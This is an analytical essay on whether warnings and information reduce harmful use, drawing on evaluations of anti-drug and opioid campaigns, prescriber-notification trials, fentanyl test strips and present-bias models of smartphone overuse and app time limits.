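People often start taking opioids because a doctor or dentist prescribes them. A patient recovering from surgery takes the pills as directed and may think little about addiction until they try to stop and have withdrawal symptoms. Learning that the drug is addictive may not help much by then. It might help more to warn patients earlier, or to warn prescribers.

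### A campaign that may have encouraged marijuana use

Between 1998 and 2004 the US government spent nearly $1 billion on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, one of the best-studied attempts to reach people early. The campaign, which focused on marijuana, aimed to keep people aged 9 to 18 from trying drugs and to persuade occasional users to stop. Hornik and Jacobsohn (2009), in *The Best Laid Plans*, describe advertisements about how to refuse drugs, the benefits of avoiding them, and the damage they do to schoolwork and sport.

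Congress required an evaluation of the campaign. Robert Hornik, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 8,117 young people and interviewed them again up to three times by June 2004. Participants heard the questions through headphones and answered on a touch screen, so nobody else at home could tell what their answers were. They also watched recent campaign advertisements and said how often they had seen each one.

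Because the campaign was national, the researchers compared young people who had seen many advertisements with those who had seen few, and adjusted for differences such as school performance, friends' marijuana use and willingness to take risks. They also tested whether the exposure reported at one interview predicted beliefs and behaviour at the next, a year or more later. The second test makes it less likely that a link arose because marijuana users remembered the advertisements differently.

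The campaign did well by the usual standards of advertising. The final report, Orwin, Cadell and colleagues' *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (2006), found that the share of young people who recalled seeing the campaign's television advertisements at least weekly rose from 37% in 2000 to 74% in early 2004. Young people rated the advertisements favourably and liked those from 2003 more than those from 2000.

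Past-year marijuana use among those aged 12½ to 18 hardly changed, from 17.1% in 2000 to 16.7% in early 2004. Young people who had seen more of the campaign's advertisements did not have stronger intentions to avoid marijuana. The campaign also seems not to have helped existing users quit. Among 1,367 who had used marijuana in the previous year, about a quarter had stopped by the next interview, but exposure to the advertisements did not predict who stopped.

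Some results were the opposite of what the campaign intended. The table shows how young people who had not used marijuana at one interview answered at the next.

| At the next interview | Saw few anti-drug ads of any kind | Saw many | Saw few of the campaign's TV ads | Saw many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definitely did not intend to use marijuana | 82.3% | 78.4%* | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| Thought few other young people used it regularly | 55.1% | 52.9% | 62.7% | 53.5%* |
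| Had started using it | 10.7% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 12.1% |

"Many" means at least 12 a month. "Few" means fewer than four a month for advertisements of any kind, and less than one a month for the campaign's own. An asterisk marks a statistically significant relationship with exposure.

The evaluators suggest that the advertisements made drug use look common. A teenager who keeps seeing warnings about marijuana may conclude that many people their age smoke it. Few of the early advertisements said that most young people do not use drugs, although the campaign had planned to make that point.

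The evidence fits this explanation. Young people who recalled more of the campaign's advertisements were more likely to think that others used marijuana regularly. Of those who thought at least some of their peers did, 21% had started using it a year later, compared with 9% of those who thought few or none did. But teenagers whose friends smoke marijuana will correctly think it is common, and they may be more likely to try it for other reasons, such as being offered it.

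The unfavourable effect on beliefs is probably real. Orwin and colleagues report 48 tests of delayed effects in separate periods of the campaign. Seven were statistically significant, all in the unfavourable direction, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant unfavourable result. The evidence that the campaign increased marijuana use is much weaker. Only one of ten tests for an effect on starting marijuana use was significant, and that result depends partly on an unusually low rate of starting among those who had seen the fewest advertisements, which the evaluators could not explain.

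The one significant increase in starting marijuana use came after October 2002, when the campaign switched to harder-hitting advertisements about the drug's consequences and required each one to be pretested. Pretesting and good ratings therefore did not ensure that the advertisements worked. *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms* summarizes a separate analysis of the campaign, which found that cannabis users who liked the advertisements later used less. But users who already wanted to stop may have been more likely to like them.

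The evaluation is good evidence that the campaign failed and weaker evidence that it made things worse. Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes congressional auditors who noted higher rates of starting drug use among girls and 12½- to 13-year-olds with more exposure to the campaign. But Scheier (2010) reanalysed the survey data and got different results from the earlier reports. A simpler explanation for the lack of benefit is that the advertisements added very little, since they took up about a minute of a young person's week and two-thirds of young people already received drug education at school.

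The campaign also tried to inform parents so that they would influence their children. Parents who had seen more of its advertisements were more likely to talk to their children about drugs and to believe in keeping track of where their children were. Between 2000 and 2004, the share of parents who reported at least two conversations about drugs in six months rose from 79% to 85%, but the share of young people who reported such conversations with their parents fell from 54% to 49%. The evaluators found little evidence that reaching parents changed what their children believed or did.

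A later version of the campaign, "Above the Influence", presented avoiding drugs as a way to be independent, much as the "truth" campaign had done with cigarettes. Drug Policy Facts quotes an evaluation by Michael Slater and colleagues in which young people who had seen more of the campaign were less likely to start using marijuana. It also relied on self-reports, but it suggests that anti-drug advertising does not have to backfire.

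### What opioid campaigns measured

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched its Rx Awareness campaign in 2017 for adults aged 25 to 54 who had taken opioids. In its videos, people recovering from addiction and relatives of people who died from overdoses describe their experiences. The campaign's stated goals include reducing the misuse of prescription opioids.

Its published results mostly concern how people reacted to the advertisements. CDC's factsheet *Educating Americans About the Risks of Prescription Opioids* reports that 83% to 89% of people who saw them found them effective. Afterwards, 68% said they intended to ask their doctor about alternatives to opioids if they needed pain relief, and 74% said they planned to avoid prescription opioids. Many may already have had these plans, since the factsheet does not compare them with people who had not seen the campaign.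 It also gives no figures for misuse or overdoses.

The 74% is also hard to interpret because it combines plans to avoid taking opioids as medicine with plans to avoid taking them recreationally. Someone who plans to refuse pills after an operation, and may end up in unnecessary pain, counts the same as someone who plans to stop taking a friend's pills.

ICF, the contractor that helped create the campaign, calls it highly effective on its web page *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* and says it is helping to change behaviour. Its evidence is the number of people reached and what they said they planned to do. The CDC was more careful in a request to survey people about its opioid advertisements, writing that the survey would test whether the messages were clear and persuasive and was not intended to assess the campaign's impact.

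Truth Initiative, the non-profit behind the "truth" campaign, ran a similar campaign called The Truth About Opioids in six media markets from September 2019 to June 2020. Rath, Perks and colleagues (2021), in *Educating Young Adults about Opioid Misuse*, surveyed people aged 18 to 34 before and after the opioid campaign. Those who remembered it well had about 2.5 times the odds of agreeing with its central claim, that opioid dependence can begin in just five days. They also had 59% higher odds of agreeing that someone like them could become dependent, and were more likely to say they would talk to a friend about the opioid epidemic.

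However, people who remembered the campaign were no more likely than others to think that taking prescription opioids without a doctor's advice is risky. The study also shrank from 4,765 participants in the first survey to 1,434 in the second, and the researchers worked for the organization that ran the campaign.

Rath and colleagues asked participants whether they had misused opioids in the past 30 days, but used the answers only to adjust for differences between participants. They say that nine months was too short to expect a change in behaviour. Their sample was also too small to detect one, since only 63 participants had misused opioids in that month. If the campaign had stopped a fifth of them, about 13 fewer people would have reported misuse, and a drop that small could easily occur by chance.

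The HEALing Communities Study, an effort to reduce overdose deaths, included campaigns in 67 hard-hit communities across four states. *Stigma and efficacy beliefs regarding opioid use disorder treatment and naloxone* reports that people who recognized the campaign messages became less prejudiced about addiction. But residents of communities that ran the campaigns were not clearly more likely to recognize the messages than residents of communities still waiting for them, so the change in attitudes may have had another cause.

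These campaigns may still have prevented some misuse that nobody measured. General awareness may also help patients accept a doctor's decision to prescribe less. *Learning from the implementation of a surgical opioid reduction initiative* describes interviews at a health system that was cutting the opioids it gave to surgical patients. Patients already knew about addiction from the news, friends or earlier operations, and were receptive to the plan. Some did not fill prescriptions they thought they did not need. In this case knowledge helped people who were not dependent and whose doctors were offering them a way to manage with fewer pills.

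### Telling prescribers about a death

Most doctors know that opioids can kill, but they may never learn that one of their own patients has died. Jason Doctor, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, and colleagues tested what happens when they find out. In KFF Health News' *Clinicians Who Learn Of A Patient's Opioid Death Modestly Cut Back*, Doctor says the crisis always seems to be happening elsewhere when clinicians don't know of any deaths in their own practice.

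The trial, published in *Science* in 2018, covered 826 clinicians in San Diego County who had prescribed to 167 people who later died of overdoses. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would receive a letter from the county medical examiner that reported the death, advised on safer prescribing, and directed them to a state prescription database. Over the next three months, the amount of opioids dispensed to these clinicians' patients fell by 9.7% more than in the group without letters. USC Schaeffer Center's *Opioid Prescribing Decreases After Learning of a Patient's Fatal Overdose* reports that clinicians who received the letter were also 7% less likely to start a new patient on opioids.

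Doctor, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing*, followed the clinicians for a year. Between the fourth and twelfth months, the letter group still reduced its prescribing by 7.1% more than the control group, though the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from 0.4% to 13.8%. It also continued to start fewer new patients on opioids.

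This evidence is stronger than the evidence from the opioid campaigns. The researchers used records of filled prescriptions, so clinicians could not exaggerate how much they had changed. The clinicians also had not volunteered, which avoids a weakness of the cigarette pack trials. The control group was essential because prescribing was falling anyway. By the later period, the average weekly amount per prescriber had dropped by about 60% in the letter group and 57% in the group without letters.

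It is less clear that awareness caused the difference. *Opioid Prescribing Found to Drop After Physicians Notified of Patient Death* (Psychiatric News, 2018) quotes the researchers' suggestion that clinicians may prescribe more carefully when they feel watched. A letter from a medical examiner may have this effect even on a doctor who learns nothing from it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to send some clinicians a letter with the same signature and advice but no news of a death.

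Advice on when to act made the letter more effective. Officials in Los Angeles County already required the standard letter. In *A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing*, Doctor, Kelley and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 541 clinicians there to receive either that letter or one that added a plan to keep the recommendations close at hand when their next patient came in with pain. Clinicians who received the plan cut the opioids they prescribed by about 13% more than those who received the standard letter. Both groups had learned of a death, so the difference came from helping clinicians act on their intentions.

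Prescribers are easier to influence than dependent patients in that they don't go through withdrawal when they write fewer prescriptions. A doctor's decision to prescribe less can also affect dozens of patients. But nobody has run a trial comparing letters to doctors with letters to patients, and the public campaigns look weaker partly because their evaluators measured little.

Neither letter trial measured whether patients were better off, and a smaller prescription may protect one patient from addiction but leave another in pain or withdrawal. In San Diego, the lasting reduction was clearest for new patients, who had the most to gain from not starting. The letters did not clearly reduce high-dose prescriptions after the first three months. Many patients on high doses are likely to be dependent, and a sudden cut could push some of them to buy opioids elsewhere.

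### Fentanyl and the difference between using less and using more safely

Letters to prescribers cannot reach people who buy drugs from a dealer. Much of what dealers now sell contains fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin, and they press some of it into pills that look like ordinary medicines. A teenager who knows that heroin is dangerous may not suspect that a pill sold as a painkiller contains fentanyl.

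This matters because far more teenagers take pills than heroin. *The public health risks of counterfeit pills* reports that 5% of American students aged 18 had used prescription pills recreationally, while 0.3% had ever used heroin. The overdose death rate among people aged 14 to 18 doubled between 2019 and 2020, and the paper describes a strong link between this increase and counterfeit pills.

*Awareness Gap* (2026), from the Alumni Association of the University of Michigan, describes a study in which most eighth graders underestimated the dangers of fentanyl. A warning about counterfeit pills can therefore tell young people something new, unlike another reminder that drugs are harmful. ONDCP, the White House drug policy office that had run the campaign against marijuana, worked with the Ad Council on "Real Deal on Fentanyl", a campaign about the danger of illicit fentanyl and about naloxone,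 a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses.

There is little evidence so far that fentanyl education keeps teenagers away from pills. Texas requires schools to teach students in grades 6 to 12 about fentanyl every year. *Education Improves Perceived Control but Not Risk Identification in Adolescents Regarding Fentanyl*, a study in a rural part of the state, found that students who had received this education were more likely to feel in control in situations involving drugs, but no more confident that they could identify fentanyl and no more likely to intend to avoid it. Feeling more in control could help a student refuse a pill, but it could also be false confidence, because a counterfeit can look just like the real medicine.

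Other audiences already know the main facts. The CDC compared 361 people who had seen its online advertisements about fentanyl and naloxone with 361 who had not, and found that knowledge was high overall. Such people would learn little from more publicity of the same kind.

Knowing about fentanyl may change how people use drugs. For *Extremely cheap and extremely potent*, Good, Shin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people in Oregon aged 15 to 25 who had used pills without a prescription. The participants knew that fentanyl was potent and often deadly, although some wrongly believed that touching it could cause an overdose. They described avoiding pills from uncertain sources, carrying naloxone, and checking their drugs with fentanyl test strips.

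Measures of engagement would miss most of this. Suppose someone faces the same small risk of a fatal overdose each time they use a drug. They can roughly halve their total risk by using half as often, or by halving the risk of each use, for example by testing the drug and never taking it alone. Only the first would count as reduced use. With opioids, using less can even be dangerous for a while. People lose their tolerance when they stop, so a dose they used to survive may kill them if they relapse.

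A test strip can show whether a particular drug contains fentanyl, which no advertisement can do. In *Responding to a surge in overdose deaths*, a worker at a syringe programme estimated that 90% of people do something different after a positive result. Some use less or inject more slowly, others tell friends or have naloxone ready, and a few throw the drug away. Another worker worried about strips missing fentanyl, and a third thought they were losing their value for people who already have a tolerance to it. People with no tolerance have the most to gain from a warning but, in the third worker's experience, usually don't test.

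*Fentanyl Test Strip Use and Overdose Risk Reduction Behaviors* followed 732 people who used drugs. Those who were using strips at the start later reported taking more precautions against overdose, and taking them more often. Careful people may be more likely to pick up strips, so this does not show that the strips made them careful. Even if the strips did help, the result concerns safer use and is not evidence that people used less.

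*A randomized clinical trial of a theory-based fentanyl overdose education* describes the protocol for a better test, a trial with 500 people in Rhode Island. Half would receive fentanyl test strips, training and counselling sessions, and the other half would receive standard overdose education, with a year of follow-up. The trial can show whether the whole package prevents overdoses, but it cannot separate the effect of the strips from that of the counselling.

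### When the pill changed

In August 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced OxyContin, its widely misused opioid painkiller, with a version that resisted misuse. People could crush the original pill and snort or inject it to get the full dose at once. *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment* explains that the new pill was hard to break, crush or dissolve. This change did not rely on anyone knowing about the drug's dangers, so it shows what can happen when a restriction replaces a warning.

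*Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* credits the new pill and efforts to reduce prescribing with a fall in overdoses from prescribed opioids. But it warns that these changes may also have pushed people with untreated addictions toward heroin and fentanyl, which were cheaper and easier to get. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* describes a study of people entering treatment for opioid dependence between 2009 and 2012, in which the share using heroin rose after the new pill appeared.

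Heroin use might have risen anyway, so comparing states is more informative. The new pill replaced the old one nationwide, but it mattered most where many people had been misusing OxyContin. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* reports that heroin deaths increased most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest, as one would expect if people switched because of the new pill. But those states may have differed in other ways, and the authorities were also closing "pill mills", clinics that supplied opioids with little medical supervision.

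Researchers still disagree about how much of the rise the new pill caused. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* calls the findings on such policies mixed and cites research indicating that people had begun switching to heroin before 2010. It adds that only a small proportion of people prescribed opioids seem to move on to heroin. The new pill probably sped up a shift that had already started.

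Many of the people affected were not patients whom a doctor could have steered toward treatment. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* cites a 2007 study of people entering addiction treatment, in which 78% of those who had used OxyContin said nobody had prescribed it to them for a medical reason. A letter to prescribers would not have reached them, and they did not need a campaign to tell them the drug was addictive. When their dependence went untreated, making one pill harder to misuse gave them a reason to find another drug.

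*Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics* notes that prescription opioid use fell after 2011 but opioid deaths did not. Fewer patients may have become addicted through medical treatment, while many who were already addicted moved to illegal drugs. The paper argues that people also switch products when they learn that one is harmful, and that the result depends on the replacement. Switching from sugary drinks to diet ones is probably beneficial, but switching from OxyContin to heroin put people in more danger. A blocker that covers only one app could cause a milder version of this problem if the user moves to a worse app.

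## Knowing one's own lack of self-control

Economists have a simple model of why people who know a product's dangers still break their own plans to use it less. It also helps predict which people a warning will deter.

### Present bias over one evening

The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, describe the usual formula for present bias, the extra weight that people give to immediate rewards. In words, it is:

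U = u(now) + β × (sum of discounted later utilities)

The utilities are the pleasures and pains a person experiences at each moment, and U is the value they put on a choice when they make it. Discounting gives a utility less weight the further away it is, and β (beta) shrinks all future utilities by the same proportion. A person with a β of 1 has no present bias, while a β of 0.6 gives tomorrow's pleasures and pains 60% of the weight they would otherwise have.

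Suppose an evening's scrolling gives someone 10 units of pleasure that evening and 14 units of harm the next day, through tiredness and lost time. Their β is 0.6, and they do not discount the future in any other way. The day before, both lie in the future, so they value the evening at 0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4 and plan not to scroll. When the evening comes, only the harm is still in the future, so scrolling is worth 10 − (0.6 × 14) = +1.6. They scroll, even though their information and tastes have not changed.

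If a warning then convinces them that the harm is 16, scrolling is still worth 10 − (0.6 × 16) = +0.4, so they keep scrolling. They stop only if they believe the harm is more than about 16.7 (10 ÷ 0.6).

| β | Believed cost | Value a day ahead | Value that evening | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 14 | −2.4 | +1.6 | Plans not to scroll, but scrolls |
| 0.6 | 16 | −3.6 | +0.4 | Plans not to scroll, but scrolls |
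| 0.6 | 17 | −4.2 | −0.2 | Does not scroll |
| 1 | 8 | +2 | +2 | Plans to scroll, and does |
| 1 | 14 | −4 | −4 | Does not scroll |
| 0.6 | 8 | +1.2 | +5.2 | Plans to scroll, and does |

A person without present bias who thought the cost was 8 stops scrolling once they learn it is 14. Information corrects a mistaken belief, but it does not always overcome present bias. The person in the last row has both a mistaken belief and present bias. After learning the true cost, they plan not to scroll, but that evening they scroll anyway. A researcher who measured only intentions would count this warning as a success.

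In this example, warnings can still work for some people with present bias. If the true cost is 14, accurate information is enough to stop anyone whose β is above about 0.71. An exaggerated warning that put the cost at 17 would also stop the person with a β of 0.6, but only while they believed it.

Ordinary impatience cannot explain why people abandon their plans like this. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. If that person discounted each later day at the same rate, today would matter to them about 40 times as much as a day one year from now, and nobody discounts the future that steeply. A noticeable preference for today over tomorrow must therefore come from the special weight people give to the present.

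O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn economists against using present bias to explain too much. They think differences in how much people smoke are far more likely to come from differences in taste, prices and peer pressure than from differences in present bias.

### Why only some people want a blocker

Naive users have present bias but do not foresee it. A naive user who plans not to scroll tomorrow expects to keep to that plan. A blocker would only stop them from doing something they do not expect to do, so even a free one does not seem worth the trouble of installing.

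Sophisticated users have the same bias but know that they will give in. Today, they see scrolling tomorrow evening as a loss of 2.4, and they would accept any smaller amount of trouble now to prevent it. A blocker is a commitment device, a restriction that a person sets on their own later choices. Sophisticated users have to set the blocker early, because by the evening they too would rather scroll.

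Knowing about one's own lack of self-control does not change the value of scrolling that evening, which is +1.6 for both users. In this example, this knowledge helps only if it leads the person to restrict themselves beforehand.

Knowing one's own lack of self-control can even do harm. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when people can take an immediate reward only once, those who foresee their own weakness give in sooner. Suppose someone with a β of 0.6 has a bottle of wine that would give them 10 units of pleasure this week, 15 next week or 22 the week after. If they are naive, they wait this week because they expect to hold out for the 22, which is worth 0.6 × 22 = 13.2 to them now. Next week they drink the wine, because 15 is more than 13.2. If they are sophisticated, they know they would drink it next week, so waiting is worth only 0.6 × 15 = 9, and they drink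 it now for 10.

The sophisticated drinker ends up worse off because expecting to fail later removes the reason to hold out today. This resembles the argument that calling a product addictive weakens restraint, except that here the person's expectation is accurate. The effect is probably strongest where restraint helps only if it lasts, as when someone quits smoking. It matters less for a single evening on a phone, since going to bed on time helps even if the person stays up late the next night.

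### Addicts who plan ahead

In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a different account, known as rational addiction. In their model, using a product now increases the desire to use it later, which is called habit formation. But their users foresee this effect and have no present bias. They take up smoking only if they expect the pleasure to outweigh all the later drawbacks, including the habit itself.

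If this account is right, heavy users consume about as much as they planned to and would pay nothing for a blocker. A warning works if they learn from it of a harm they had underestimated, and it can work on people already addicted as well as on beginners. This is close to Viscusi's view of young smokers, in which the only question is whether they know the risks.

The model also predicts that users will respond to changes before they happen. A smoker who learns that cigarettes will cost much more next year should start cutting down now, so that the habit is weaker when the price rises. A smoker who ignores habit formation would not cut down until the price rose.

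### An experiment that tested both accounts

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested these predictions with logged data in their 2020 experiment, which is also the source of the estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They recruited American adults aged 18 to 64 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention smartphone use. Participants installed an app that recorded what was on their screen every five seconds. The main results cover 1,933 people and their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

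The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks, up to $150. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the group that was offered no bonus. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. This is good evidence of habit formation.

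Participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. If they had fully accounted for habit formation, they would have started cutting back at once to make the later reduction easier. The researchers calculate that participants' use should have fallen by about 16 minutes a day during the wait. In the second half of the wait, it fell by only 2 minutes a day, or 12% of the drop expected under rational addiction.

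When asked to forecast their use, participants receiving the bonus predicted fairly accurately that it would stay lower after the payments ended. They understood habit formation but behaved almost as if they did not, so they would have learned little from a message explaining it.

The 12% depends partly on which part of the wait is counted. The researchers left out the first half, when use fell more, because people who planned ahead should have cut back most just before the bonus began. When they included it, the estimated share of habit formation that people took into account rose from about 10% to a little over a quarter. This higher estimate is imprecise, but it is still far from full foresight.

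The second part of the experiment tested whether people would restrict themselves. A random 60% of participants, chosen independently of the bonus, could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When they reached a limit, some participants could extend their time immediately, some had to wait between 2 and 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all.

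Participants were not paid to set limits, but 89% of those with access to the feature set limits at some point that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the final three weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to the feature lowered use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for another three weeks. These results are hard to reconcile with rational addiction, because a person who always keeps to their plans gains nothing from restricting themselves.

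Participants were also slightly naive. Before each forecast, the researchers told them how much they had used the apps over the previous three weeks and offered a small reward for accuracy. People with neither the bonus nor the limits still used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they predicted, an error of 4%. The smokers who overestimated their chances of abstaining by nearly 100% were far more naive. However, they had to predict a change in their behavior, while the phone users could mostly repeat a number they had just seen.

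### How firm is the estimate of a third?

The researchers built an economic model to estimate how much people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems. It treats temptation as a fixed amount added to the value of each hour of use, instead of discounting future payoffs by β, but it makes similar predictions.

They assumed that the limits removed temptation completely, so they took the fall in use over the first three weeks, 24.3 minutes a day, as temptation's direct effect. They then allowed for habit formation, which they estimated from how the bonus's effect faded. They estimated that each one-minute cut in daily use eventually weakens the habit enough to cut use by about another 0.49 minutes, which weakens the habit further. The total effect is 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153 minutes.

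In an online appendix, Allcott and colleagues repeat the calculation under other assumptions. The table gives some of the results.

| How they measured temptation | Use caused by self-control problems, in minutes a day (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Effect of the limits (main estimate) | 48 (34 to 75) |
| The same, weighted to look more like US adults | 52 (32 to 112) |
| What people would give up to keep the limits | 62 (43 to 103) |
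| What people would give up to get the bonus | 71 (49 to 116) |
| Effect of the limits, if they removed 38.5% of temptation | 123 (85 to 155) |
| What people would give up to keep the limits, on the same assumption | 43 (30 to 71) |

The 38.5% comes from asking people how much less they would ideally have used their phones. People with limits still wished they had used them 9.5% less, compared with 15% for people without limits, so the limits seem to have removed only part of the problem.

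The estimate based on the bonus is a useful check because it does not rely on the limits. If participants had believed they had no self-control problems, they would have accepted about $39 on average in place of the bonus, but they wanted about $64. The difference suggests that they valued the bonus partly as an incentive to change.

Most of these estimates are higher than 48 minutes, so the researchers call their main figure conservative. However, they all include the long-run effect of habit, which roughly doubles the direct effect of temptation. If habit works this way, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as people's habits weakened. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.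 The experiment therefore shows directly that limits reduced use by about a sixth, while the estimate of a third relies on the model.

Participants with limits shifted some of the time they saved to other uses, spending 12 more minutes a day on other phone apps and reporting about 4 more on other devices. The 31% figure therefore covers only the six apps, and total screen time might fall by much less.

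People may also set limits for reasons that have little to do with knowing their own weakness. *Who Chooses Commitment?*, by Carrera, Royer and colleagues, reports an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. Mistaken beliefs and errors in judging what a contract was worth influenced who signed contracts that committed them to going more often. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept using limits for weeks, and that people who set stricter limits scored higher on questionnaires about addiction. This makes confusion an unlikely explanation for most of the demand for limits. But the researchers asked participants in surveys what limits they would like and encouraged them to set those limits, which probably raised how many people set them.

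The timing and the sample raise further doubts. The experiment began early in the coronavirus pandemic, and 88% of participants said the outbreak had increased their phone use. Two-thirds of the sample had a college degree, compared with 30% of US adults. Weighting the results corrects for differences in education, age, sex, race and income, but not for whatever makes someone willing to install an app that tracks their phone.

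In a June 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues repeat the estimate of about a third and discuss how far it still applies. The main effects were similar for participants under 30, but the experiment included nobody under 18. The model also leaves out how one person's use draws in their friends, which could make self-control problems cause more use across a population.

The brief also distinguishes overuse from harm, since someone can spend too long on an app and still be better off with it than without it. The researchers estimate that overuse costs each user about $4.62 over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across the United States. But they cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

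### When each decision lasts a minute

Short videos have become much more popular since 2020 and may have changed how addictive social media is. Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Renjie Bao of Princeton University about an American platform that shows dramas in one-minute episodes. Bao inferred how much viewers planned to watch from how much credit they bought, and found that paying users watched 82% more than they intended. The paper also estimates that temptation extends about 11 minutes ahead on average, which is long enough to cover the next episode.

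The earlier example shows why this could matter. Suppose the evening's scrolling lasts an hour and only the first 11 minutes of pleasure count as "now". Someone who had to accept or refuse the whole hour would value its pleasure at about 6.7 instead of 10 and its cost at 8.4, so they would refuse. If they decide one minute at a time, with the same knowledge, they value each minute's pleasure at 0.17 and its cost at only 0.14, so they keep scrolling.

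Bao's result depends on whether purchases show how much viewers plan to watch. A viewer might buy a little credit because they expect to watch little, or because they do not yet know whether they will like the drama. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a similar puzzle about people who keep buying snacks in small packets. These buyers may be sophisticated and rationing themselves, or naive and convinced each time that they will not want more.

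The 82% is compatible with the 4% forecasting error in the 2020 experiment because people can know roughly how much they use their phones over three weeks and still misjudge each sitting. Bao's participants were also paying to watch a drama, so they may have been unusually keen to see what happened next.

### What a warning about self-control could add

Allcott and colleagues used their model to predict that average use would fall by 0 to 2 minutes a day if people understood their own temptation perfectly but still felt it, and by 48 minutes if they felt no temptation.

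The zero is less informative than it looks because it comes from a version of the model in which people consider only the present, so their beliefs about the future cannot affect what they do. The 2 minutes comes from the version in which people look ahead. The calculation also leaves out anyone who would respond to the knowledge by setting a limit, which is the main way the knowledge could help.

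Many participants seem to have already known about their weakness. At the start, only about 5% of the people surveyed used an app to limit their phone use, but nearly nine in ten set limits once the researchers gave them a tool and guided them through it. Commercial tools may have been too expensive or too easy to get around, or people may not have known about them. For these users, a message about how to set a limit would probably be more useful than another about temptation.

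In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest that digital literacy lessons could help people who are less aware of their problem. The lessons would explain how features like autoplay hold attention and which tools work. The brief cites a forthcoming experiment in which college students who took a digital wellness programme reported fewer signs of addiction, though the programme may also have changed how they answered the questions.

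Teenagers may respond less because, according to the brief, they may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them. A 14-year-old who sees nothing wrong with four hours a day has no limit for a blocker to enforce, however well they understand their own self-control.

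## Blockers, time limits and self-exclusion

People who know they will give in later can choose among many tools, which differ mainly in how hard they are to undo. Usage displays don't restrict use. People can dismiss reminders, and the time limits built into many phones, with a tap. A delay makes people wait before letting them in. A hard block keeps them out until they change a setting or delete the blocker. Legal self-exclusion is harder still to undo, because gambling companies must turn people away for months or years, even those who change their minds.

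In the earlier present bias example, an evening's scrolling was worth +1.6 at the moment of decision. A tool would stop that person only if getting past it were unpleasant enough to outweigh the 1.6, so a reminder that takes one tap to dismiss should fail. But much phone use begins out of habit, without any such calculation. Someone who opens Instagram while the kettle boils may put the phone away at a very small obstacle, because they never particularly wanted to open it.

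### Displays, targets and reminders

Usage displays are the weakest tool, but they are appealing. Zimmermann describes a follow-up study in which people were more interested in tools that track phone use than in tools that restrict it, although they acknowledged that restrictions were better at reducing screen time. One explanation is that tracking itself feels like progress. SciLogs' *How to stop overusing your phone* cites research in which tracking and notifications had no effect on use.

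Setting a target seems to do little if nothing enforces it. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* reports four studies from 2026 by Carleton University psychologist Andrea Howard and colleagues. The first three randomly assigned 644 iPhone users under 30 either to carry on as usual or to limit their social media use for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes a day. Participants sent in screenshots of their logged screen time. They had been averaging nearly three hours a day, and of the 346 people in the limit groups who provided later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes a day in even one week.

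In the fourth study, with 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to 60 minutes and sent daily reminders. More than half of those asked to cut back never met the target on any of the 21 days, and only two people met it every day. The limited group's use fell somewhat, but not significantly more than the control group's. In all four studies, well-being was no better in the groups with a limit. Because so few people complied, these results are good evidence that asking people to cut down does not work, but they don't reliably show what would happen to people who did.

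Other trials had better results with people who had more reason to change. PsyPost's *Experiment finds limiting social media use can reduce mental health issues* describes a trial of a 60-minute limit among distressed young people who were heavy users and already willing to cut back. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the same limit reduced loneliness among young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety.

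In 2023 TikTok tried a 60-minute limit on a much larger scale, making it the default for users under 18, who can enter a passcode to keep watching. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024), in *States probed TikTok for years*, report that teenagers' average use in the company's own tests fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by 1.4%. The figures come from documents exposed by a faulty redaction in a Kentucky lawsuit. In the same documents, one project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," and an executive said that TikTok's videos suggesting a break were useful as a talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

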